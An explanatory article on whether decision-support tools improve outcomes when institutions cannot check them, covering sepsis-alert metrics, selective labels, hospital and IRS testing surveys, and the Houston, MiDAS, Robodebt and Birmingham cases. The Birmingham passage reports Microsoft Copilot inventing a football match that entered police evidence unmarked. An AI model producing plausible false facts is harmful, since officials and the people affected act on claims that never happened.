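# Do AI-assisted decisions improve outcomes when an institution cannot evaluate the AI?

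## What does it mean to be unable to evaluate an AI tool?

Hospitals, courts, tax offices and welfare agencies use software that scores, ranks or recommends, and a member of staff then decides what to do. Here, "tool" means any such software, from a points formula that fits on a card to a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to produce text. An organisation can find out whether its decisions improve after it adopts a tool, but many buyers lack the skills to do so.

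A small hospital with no data scientists might buy a tool that warns nurses about sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. One such tool is the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical records company Epic Systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025. Suppose the small hospital starts using it too, and six months later its medical director asks whether it is any good.

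### Three things the hospital may not know

The hospital may lack knowledge of the subject, such as whether a patient has sepsis. It may lack knowledge of measurement, such as how often the alerts are right on its own wards and whether patients fare better because of them. Or it may lack knowledge of the technology, such as how the software turns blood pressures and laboratory results into a score and when that score is likely to be wrong.

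Even a hospital full of excellent doctors can have no idea how often its tool is right, because each doctor sees only a fraction of the alerts and nobody goes back to count the septic patients who never triggered one. Evaluating a tool mostly requires being able to count these results. It doesn't require knowing how the tool works, just as anyone with a known weight can check a kitchen scale. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's tool by comparing its scores with who went on to develop sepsis, over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Similarly, the maker of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, publishes little about its inner workings, but the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) draw on in *Man and Machine* still report accuracy figures for it.

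Measurement still relies on the other two kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows the subject has to supply the benchmark, a set of independently established right answers for scoring the tool. Some familiarity with the technology helps an evaluator know where to look. For example, Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases began in that window, so those patients had no usable warning. An evaluator who followed Epic's advice and excluded these patients without checking how many there were would get a respectable figure for the remaining 70 per cent and miss the gap.

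### How often is it right?

The obvious number to ask for is accuracy, the share of cases that the tool gets right. It is a poor guide when the thing to be predicted is rare. If 5 per cent of cases are positive, a tool that never flags anyone is right 95 per cent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the point with arrestees and reoffending, but a real hospital shows it just as well. At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, 1.8 per cent of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. That is the base rate. Applied to 10,000 patients, with the alert threshold where Wong and colleagues put it, the rates they measured there work out roughly like this:

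| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 108 | 390 |
| No alert | 72 | 9,430 |

The tool is right in about 95 per cent of cases. If it were switched off and its silence counted as a prediction that nobody has sepsis, the figure would rise to 98.2 per cent. That is no reason to switch it off, because it would then find none of the 180 septic patients. The figure would rise because accuracy counts a missed case of sepsis and a needless alert as equal mistakes, and the needless alerts are more numerous.

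More useful figures separate the two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, here 108 out of 180, or 60 per cent. False alarms can be measured as a share of patients without sepsis, 4 per cent of whom set off an alert, or as a share of all alerts, about four in five of which are false. Both figures are accurate, so a salesman could truthfully quote the 4 per cent even though most of the alerts nurses receive are false.

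The gap between those two numbers depends on the base rate, or how common sepsis is among the patients, which is one reason a result from one hospital may not carry over to the next. At Oregon Health & Science University, the tool raised alarms on 12 per cent of patients without sepsis, three times the MetroHealth rate. Yet 26 per cent of its alerts were right, compared with 20 per cent at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon.

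Evaluators often prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Epic's tool scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems. But the AUC depends on what the evaluator counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the same product, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once. When every prediction counts separately, which is closer to what a nurse on shift experiences, the AUC falls to 0.62, with around 24 false alerts for each true one.

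The AUC also does not measure calibration. A tool is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent fall ill, and likewise for other levels of risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking of patients would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get an estimate low enough to steer her away from the more extensive operation.

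Using the ovarian model also requires a threshold, the level of risk at which doctors act. Doctors often recommend 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent, which correspond to nineteen and one and a half unnecessary operations per cancer. The choice depends on how bad each mistake is, so it cannot be made by statistics. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that good discrimination (a high AUC) and good calibration do not establish that doctors should use a model.

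### Outcomes that nobody sees

This counting requires eventually learning the right answer, which the decision itself often prevents. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others. Court records show whether the released defendants came back to court, but nobody can know whether the detained ones would have. The judge's decisions therefore determine which cases have known outcomes, and those cases may differ from the rest in ways that matter.

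Detained defendants, if released, might not have behaved like released defendants with the same age and criminal record, because the judge may have detained them for something that is not in the record, such as a gang tattoo. Using the outcomes of similar released defendants to fill the gap could therefore give the wrong answer. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) states that all methods for filling in the missing outcomes rest on assumptions that no one can verify.

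Past records can test a tool's decisions where it is stricter than the human decision-maker, but not where it is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the tool would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. When the tool would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a tool will widen access to credit or reduce the number of people in jail.

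Random assignment rescues part of the comparison. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge at a bail hearing saw a risk score. (The choice there is between release on a signature and a demand for cash bail.) A judge errs by releasing on signature someone who then offends, which is visible, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved anyway, which is not. Write *N* for the unknown share of all arrestees who would behave if released on signature. Then

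needless cash bail = *N* − (released on signature and behaved).

The last term can be observed. Because the two groups were formed at random, *N* is the same in both, and it cancels when the error rate without the score is subtracted from the error rate with it. The difference therefore shows whether the score made judges err more or less often, but not how often they err. This holds only if the score affects the arrestee's conduct through the judge's decision alone, so the judge must not, for example, announce the score in court.

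The sepsis tool has a similar problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis doctors never suspected was counted as healthy, and if the tool flagged that patient, the flag counted as a false alarm. An alert could also prompt doctors to order the culture and antibiotics that would then count as confirming it. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against this second effect.

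### Good predictions and good decisions

Even if the hospital knows that its tool predicts well, it may not know whether the tool predicts better than people do, or whether people make better decisions with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would call the first of these predictive validity, and they treat the other two as separate questions.

A tool can predict well and still be no better than the staff, for example if its high scores go to patients whom any nurse would already be watching. Wong and colleagues checked for this by counting only the scores that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUC dropped slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and in the cases the tool caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site. This is encouraging, but the lead times leave out the cases that the doctors caught and the tool missed.

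A tool can also outperform the staff without changing their decisions, because they ignore it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, which may be wise or foolish. In Dane County, judges who saw the score overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. The hospital's computer system can count overrides automatically, but the hospital cannot count cases of overreliance because it does not know which recommendations were wrong.

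When researchers know the right answers, they can compare people alone, the tool alone, and people with the tool. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use two terms for the possible gains in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Augmentation means that people with the tool do better than people alone. Synergy means that they do better than both people alone and the tool alone. One experiment they describe found both patterns with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the tool alone 73 per cent, and people with the tool 69 per cent, which is augmentation but not synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the tool alone 73 per cent, and people with the tool 90 per cent, which is synergy.

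The bird result also means that a tool worse than the staff can still improve their decisions, so a hospital should not reject a tool just because its doctors outperform it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the tool than people who are bad at it. If this hypothesis is right, an institution short of subject knowledge may also struggle to tell when to trust its tool. Synergy, in which people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone, is the exception. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the same meta-analysis, finds that people with AI outperform people alone by about half a standard deviation on average, but fall about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever of the two does better alone.

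### From the decision to the patient

Even a correct prediction that staff follow exactly can leave patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients pointless radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

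A hypothetical example shows why nobody might notice. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and that, when everyone received radiotherapy, 80 per cent of the slow-tumour patients and 50 per cent of the fast-tumour patients survived six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 80 per cent in the slow-tumour group but falls to 30 per cent in the fast-tumour group. The model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.75 because the patients it classed as likely to die now die more often. An evaluator who tracked only predictive performance would report an improvement.

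A tool that helps patients can also look less accurate as a result. If a sepsis alert leads to prompt and effective treatment, fewer of the flagged patients should come to harm than the tool predicted, so its calibration should get worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. To learn whether a tool helps patients, the hospital has to compare injuries and deaths with what would have happened without it. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to make that comparison, and they call for further research on whether the sepsis tool reduces deaths.

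## How often do institutions use tools they have not checked, and what has followed?

A yearly survey of American hospitals gives some idea of how many are in the position of the hypothetical hospital that buys a sepsis tool and cannot say six months later whether it works. Government auditors have asked similar questions about the US tax agency. The evidence on what happens when an unchecked tool goes badly wrong comes mostly from court cases and public inquiries.

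### American hospitals

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. McDill (2025) summarises their results in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to forecast the course of an inpatient's illness. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had tested their models for accuracy on their own or their parent organisation's data. Using the same kind of data, 44 per cent had tested for bias, which is when a model works less well for some groups of patients than for others.

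Healthcare Dive reports that testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had developed their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals using a model from their electronic records supplier were less likely to report testing than hospitals that had built one. A team that can build a model can usually test one too. Nong's team suggested other reasons for skipping tests, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*: testing costs money and brings in no revenue, and some hospitals may underestimate the possible harm or believe that nobody requires them to test.

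Nong also told McDill that poorer hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, which may suit patients very different from their own. That mismatch can matter a lot. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, had very different false alarm rates in Oregon and Cleveland. Poorer hospitals therefore tend to have the most reason to test a model on their own patients and the fewest people able to do it.

In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief based on the same survey. Of these hospitals, 82 per cent had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 71 per cent had checked all or most of them, up from 63 per cent in 2023.

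The brief reports that 80 per cent of hospitals had checked at least some of their models in 2023, while Nong reports 61 per cent from the same survey. Nong's figure most likely counts only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models. The brief's 2023 figures for those hospitals are 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, which nearly match Nong's. If her figure does count only those hospitals, some of the 39 per cent it leaves out had tested a few of their models.

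More troubling, 15 per cent of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 answered "don't know" when asked how many of their models someone had evaluated for accuracy. Since 82 per cent reported at least some checks, only about 3 per cent can have said there were none. The share answering "don't know" was 21 per cent for bias and 18 per cent for monitoring after the model went into use. The association asks for answers from the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer.

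Yet nearly all of these hospitals reported that someone was responsible for evaluating models. Two-thirds had a committee or task force for predictive models, 60 per cent held department heads accountable, and only 3 per cent said that nobody was accountable. So in some hospitals, the person best placed to know could not say whether anyone had checked the models, even though they could say who was responsible for doing so.

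The table below, with figures from Chang and colleagues, shows large differences between types of hospital. The columns on checking appear to count hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, because the figures are consistent with the overall rates of 63 and 71 per cent.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive models, 2024 | Users that checked accuracy, 2023 | Users that checked accuracy, 2024 |
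|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Uses the leading records supplier | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| Uses another records supplier | 50% | 53% | 52% |

Independent hospitals checked their predictive models least, and the gap between them and members of larger systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in one year. But independent hospitals also used these models much less (37 per cent, compared with 86 per cent of system members). Among hospitals that used them, 59 per cent of independent hospitals and 24 per cent of system members had not checked all or most of their models. That is roughly 22 per cent of all independent hospitals and 21 per cent of all system members. Since there are many more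 system members, most of the hospitals that had not done these checks belong to larger organisations, which may well employ people who could do them.

All these figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. They are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals responded. The question also covers tests on data "from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital in a large chain could answer yes because the model was tested at another hospital in the chain with a different base rate. A hospital can also answer yes after a poor test. An evaluation that left out every septic patient in the first hour after arrival, as in the Michigan example, would still count. None of the questions covers whether doctors make better decisions with the models or whether patients do better.

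*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses the 2025 survey of the same hospitals but gives no figures for checking. It reports that 69 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI. This does not show a fall from the earlier brief's 71 per cent, because the paper counts hospitals that did not know whether they used it as non-users, whereas the brief left them out. The paper also includes models that work outside the hospital's records system.

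The larger change was in generative AI, which produces new text and includes large language models. In 2025, 77 per cent of hospitals used it, more than double the 2024 rate. Its most common use was to write up consultations from recordings, in 73 per cent of hospitals. A third used it to summarise patients' records for the next shift of nurses, and a third used it to write discharge summaries.

Generative tools take a different kind of work to check. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with whether the patient developed sepsis, but to check a summary somebody has to read the whole record and decide what the summary left out. Generative tools have also spread to hospitals with less capacity to check them. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds, were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found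 no significant difference for generative AI. If these hospitals check generative tools as seldom as they check predictive ones, the number of unchecked tools in American hospitals has probably grown since 2024, although nobody has measured it.

### Tax and government offices

A tax agency should be able to learn more easily than a hospital whether its tools are right, because an audit usually reveals whether a taxpayer owed more. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses AI to score tax returns and recommend which to audit, and an official then decides. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, most of them still in development. The IRS had listed 10 in August 2022. Part of the growth comes from better record-keeping, since 43 of the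 uses began before August 2022 but were listed later. By December 2025 the list had 225 entries, according to ExecutiveGov.

While the list was growing, many of the people who could check the tools left. Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had spent some or all of their time on AI, about a tenth of its staff. Officials said most of the 63 had designed, built or overseen AI projects. The AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its people, counting contractors. A separate technology team shrank by half and stopped supporting ten of its eleven projects. The IRS later rehired some of those it had dismissed but moved many of them to other work, and a hiring freeze kept it from recruiting replacements. GAO found that the agency had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to get them.

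IRS officials told GAO that losing auditors would mean fewer completed audits, and so too little data to build new models or update old ones. The lack of data would also make existing models harder to test. Because of the selective labels problem, an agency that audits mainly the returns a model scores as risky will find the model's false alarms but few of the tax evaders the model missed, unless it also audits some returns at random.

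GAO also found that more than a quarter of the entries on the list did not explain how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency, which makes it hard to judge whether it has. The list left out several tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases.

In September 2026 a second watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reported on five tools that the IRS classes as high-impact and uses to choose which cases to work on. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that four of the five had no records of testing. ExecutiveGov adds that two of the five had no written assessment of their possible effects, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under older rules.

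This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds. The missing documents concern tests of the data that go into the models, so their absence doesn't show whether anyone had measured how often the models were right. The data tests may also have been done but not recorded. The IRS's managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked the data and judged them fit for use, and management admitted only that it had not made documenting this a priority. The IRS accepted the recommendations and said that it had introduced a standard procedure for checking data in July 2026 and would finish the impact assessments by November.

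Still, an undocumented check does little good once the person who made it has left, and many of these people had left. Whoever takes over a model without test records has to trust it or start again. The checks were also worth making because of the data warehouse that all five tools draw on. According to the inspectors, a warning on the warehouse's web page tells users not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

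An earlier TIGTA report, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), had recommended that the agency feed audit results back into the models that select cases for audit, and had called for better ways of evaluating how those models perform.

The IRS also could not tell whether its chatbots were working. According to GAO, taxpayers held nearly 25 million sessions with IRS voice bots and chatbots in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before. That count includes people who got a wrong answer or gave up. Bramwell, in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the inspector general found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable and that the agency had no performance measures for its chat applications.

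Official reports on the British government describe similar weaknesses but contain fewer figures. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that too few departments report openly on their algorithm-assisted decisions, according to UKTN. It also found that 21 of the 72 old computer systems the government considers most at risk still had no money for repairs. Neither finding shows what share of their tools departments have tested, since a department can test a tool thoroughly and publish nothing. In 2026 the same committee called for civil servants to be trained in AI (City AM, *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*). The National Audit Office, which audits the government's spending, has published questions that public bodies' audit committees should ask about AI (Digital Watch, *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*). If departments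 answered these questions in public, Britain would have data more comparable to the American figures.

### Four cases

An unchecked tool may still work well. In each of the four cases below, a public body relied on output it had not verified, and a court or official inquiry later established how that happened.

Houston's school district couldn't check its tool because the seller kept the method secret. The district paid the software company SAS to score teachers by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with those of other pupils in Texas, and it used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. Teachers sued. According to the judgment in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district admitted that it did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information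 available. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having much better access to the software than any teacher had.

The district was also slow to correct known mistakes. Because the scores compared teachers with one another, correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. The judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. Later that year the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

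The judge did not decide whether the scores were wrong. Publishing the formula would not have settled that either, because reproducing a score only shows that SAS calculated it correctly. Checking the scores' accuracy would have required an independent measure of how much each teacher had taught, and there was no agreed measure. The district could at least have checked, using only the scores, whether they changed sharply from year to year for teachers whose teaching had not changed.

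Michigan's unemployment agency could have checked its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, against the right answers. The agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to compare the earnings that people on unemployment benefit had declared with the wages their employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so MiDAS spread each quarter's pay evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked for the first half of a quarter and claimed benefit for the second half could therefore appear to have hidden earnings. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no reply came within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without any official having looked at the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

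Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud later that year. By 2017 it had reviewed its past fraud findings and reversed about 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between these percentages does not measure how much the staff helped. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

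An error rate this high is easy to detect. If a caseworker had picked 20 of the automatic findings at random and asked the employers for weekly pay records, about 17 would have turned out to be wrong. This check would have taken no knowledge of software and very little of statistics. The claimants knew from the start that something was wrong, but each knew about only one case, and to the agency an innocent person's complaint looked much like a guilty person's.

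Australia made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale, using a fixed rule, not AI. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported to the government with their tax records. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If the recipient did not supply payslips, the scheme divided the total by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

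Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefit for the other half while earning nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefit and would demand much of the benefit back, although everything she had reported was true. Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income is steady all year, but people who claim benefits for part of the year are very unlikely to have a steady income.

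Seeing the flaw in averaging took only basic arithmetic, and some people did see it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme started, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. In March 2017 a member of the welfare appeals tribunal came to the same conclusion in an individual case. The government did not change the scheme or appeal the decision, which would have brought the question before a higher court in public. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when a recipient's case reached the Federal Court.

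In 2020 the government said it would repay about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt is only partly a case of an institution that could not evaluate its tool. The department did not know the error rate, partly because it had largely stopped using a check it already had. Before the scheme, when the two sets of records disagreed, officials would often contact employers to find out what the person had actually earned. The new scheme saved money by leaving recipients to prove that they did not owe the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

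The most recent of the four cases involves Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a large language model. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, acting on police advice, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match against Aston Villa. The evidence from West Midlands Police cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable at first told a parliamentary committee that his force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said it came from Copilot.

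The police could have judged this output, since a glance at the fixture list would have exposed the error. The problem was that a plausible sentence had entered an official document with nothing to show that a language model had written it. When asked, the head of the force did not know where it had come from. The IRS's incomplete list of tools creates a similar risk, because managers are unlikely to check the output of a tool they don't know their staff are using.

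The harm done by the invented match is uncertain. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the evidence and concluded that the force had favoured material supporting a view it already held, so the committee might have barred the supporters anyway. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable, who retired within days.

### How far the cases generalise

In three of these cases, ordinary, readily available information would have exposed the mistake, namely payslips in Michigan and Australia and a list of football matches in Birmingham. Secrecy was an obstacle only in Houston, and even there the district could have done more with the scores it had. An institution with no data scientists could have acted on the warnings in Michigan and Australia, but those came largely from people who could not stop the tool, such as claimants and a tribunal member who could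 rule only on the case in front of him.

Inquiries are good at establishing what officials knew, because they can demand documents and question witnesses. Without the royal commission, much less would be known about what Australian officials understood in 2014. But inquiries cannot show how often unchecked tools fail. Suppose a thousand public bodies adopt tools without checking them, and four of these end in scandal. The four inquiries would produce the same findings whether the other 996 tools worked well or half of them were failing unnoticed.

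False accusations also probably make up a larger share of public scandals than of all failures, because the people accused know about them and can object. In Michigan and Australia, the government sent people letters saying they owed money, and they could take those letters to a lawyer. When a tool misses a tax evader or a patient with sepsis, nobody gets a letter. Such a failure comes to light only if somebody looks for it, as happened when a hospital ran its own test of an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model and found that it did poorly.

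The hospital surveys have the opposite limitation: they count unchecked tools but don't record what happened to the patients. A failure rate can't be calculated from the two kinds of evidence combined. That would require comparing results at institutions that had tested their tools with results at similar institutions that had not. A fair comparison would be hard because hospitals that test tend to be richer, larger and better staffed, so their patients might do better even if the testing made no difference.

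## When can advice that you cannot judge still help?

We have no fair comparison between institutions that test their tools and those that don't, but theory can still show what an institution needs to know before it can count on gaining from a tool's advice.

### Free advice and a known record

A manager might think that a tool can do no harm because the staff can always ignore it. On one condition, the manager is right. It follows from the work of the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s that free information never worsens the expected results of a decision-maker who knows how reliable it is. Write *a* for the decision, *s* for the advice and *u* for how good the result is. Then

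E[ maxₐ E(*u* | *a*, *s*) ] ≥ maxₐ E(*u* | *a*).

A decision-maker who sees advice and makes the best decision in light of it can't do worse, on average, than she would have without it, because she could still make the same decision whatever the advice was. But finding the best decision requires knowing how often the advice is right. If she thinks too highly of it, she will follow it when she shouldn't, and may do worse than if she had never seen it.

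Suppose staff at a benefits office approve or refuse claims and are right 70 per cent of the time, whether a claim is ordinary or unusual. The office buys a tool that is right on 80 per cent of ordinary claims but only 50 per cent of unusual ones, such as claims from people with several jobs. If *q* is the share of claims that are unusual, staff who always defer to the tool are right on 0.8 − 0.3*q* of all claims. Staff who defer on ordinary claims and decide the unusual ones themselves are right on 0.8 − 0.1*q*.

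| Unusual claims | Staff alone | Always defer | Defer only on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 77% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 75% |

Following the tool's advice blindly stops helping once more than a third of claims are unusual. A seller who tested the tool where 10 per cent of claims were unusual could truthfully quote an accuracy of 77 per cent, but an office where half are unusual would lose five percentage points of accuracy by relying on that figure. Something similar happened in Robodebt, which averaged benefit recipients' earnings although few of them earned the steady amounts that averaging assumes.

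An office that wrongly distrusts a good tool misses a gain but does no worse than before, so distrust is the safer mistake. The missed gain can still be large. When 10 per cent of claims are unusual, an office that ignores the tool misses a gain of seven points.

An office can tell whether blind deference improves accuracy by comparing the tool's average accuracy with its staff's on its own mix of claims, without judging any single recommendation. When 30 per cent of claims are unusual, blind deference gains only one percentage point. Another six points are possible if staff can recognise which claims are unusual, and even imperfect recognition helps. If staff decide half of the unusual claims themselves and, by mistake, a fifth of the ordinary ones, 72.6 per cent of decisions will be right. If they instead decide a random half of all claims, 70.5 per cent will be right, which is worse than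 leaving everything to the tool.

### Combining two judgements

The office could combine the tool's judgement with the staff's on every claim, instead of choosing which of them decides each one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost no rule for combining judgements is safe in all circumstances.

They consider two or more "agents", such as a doctor and a tool, who each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Every agent is well calibrated, so that Pr(*Y* = 1 | *Pᵢ* = *p*) = *p*, where *Y* is the truth (1 for yes) and *Pᵢ* is the agent's estimate. An agent working alone answers yes when the estimate is above 50 per cent. A rule *C* turns all the estimates into one answer and uses no other information. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate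 agent:

acc(*C*) ≥ min(acc₁, …, accₙ) in every possible situation.

The theorem shows that a rule is reliable, even by this seemingly low standard, only if it always follows the same agent *k*, so that *C*(*p₁*, …, *pₙ*) is *pₖ* rounded to 0 or 1. The only real exception is when some agent is completely certain. Averaging the estimates, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent can therefore all do worse than the worst agent alone.

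A hypothetical group of 100 patients shows how:

| Patients | Tool's estimate of illness | Doctor's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 45 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The tool and the doctor are both well calibrated. Each gives 50 of the same 100 patients a 90 per cent risk of illness, and 45 of those are ill. Each gives the other 50 a 40 per cent risk, and 20 of those are ill. Either alone would classify 75 patients correctly. They disagree on ten patients, all of whom are healthy. Averaging the two estimates gives each of these ten a 65 per cent risk, which classes them all as ill. Following the more confident of the two does the same. Both rules classify only 70 patients correctly.

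A hospital that had recorded both estimates and the outcomes would notice that patients were healthy whenever the tool and the doctor disagreed. By acting on that pattern, it could get 80 patients right, more than either alone. Calibration doesn't reveal such patterns, because it describes each agent separately. According to Peng and colleagues, successful methods of combining judgements rely either on data about how the agents' judgements and the outcomes are related, or on agents whose judgements are independent. An institution that doesn't check outcomes has no such data, and nobody can generally guarantee that a doctor and a tool are independent. Blackwell's result still holds because his decision-maker already knows these patterns.

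The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often averaging fails in practice. It also covers only fixed rules that use the estimates alone, whereas a doctor can examine the patient again.

The exception for certainty is useful to non-experts. Someone who is rightly certain can always overrule the tool, but being 95 per cent sure is not enough, because the cases where their judgement differs from the tool's output may be the ones they have got wrong. An officer with a fixture list could have been certain that the match in Copilot's output had never taken place. Staff who know little about a tool can therefore safely correct its plain mistakes, as long as they leave the rest alone and the tool is the better default.

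Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what has to be true of the final decisions for synergy to occur. Let *X* be the truth, *H* the person's own judgement, *A* the tool's and *F* the final decision, all of them yes or no. Assume that when the person and the tool agree, the final decision follows them. Synergy then occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

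Pr(*A* ≠ *X* | *F* = *H* ≠ *A*) > ½ (human correction)

Pr(*H* ≠ *X* | *F* = *A* ≠ *H*) > ½ (algorithmic correction)

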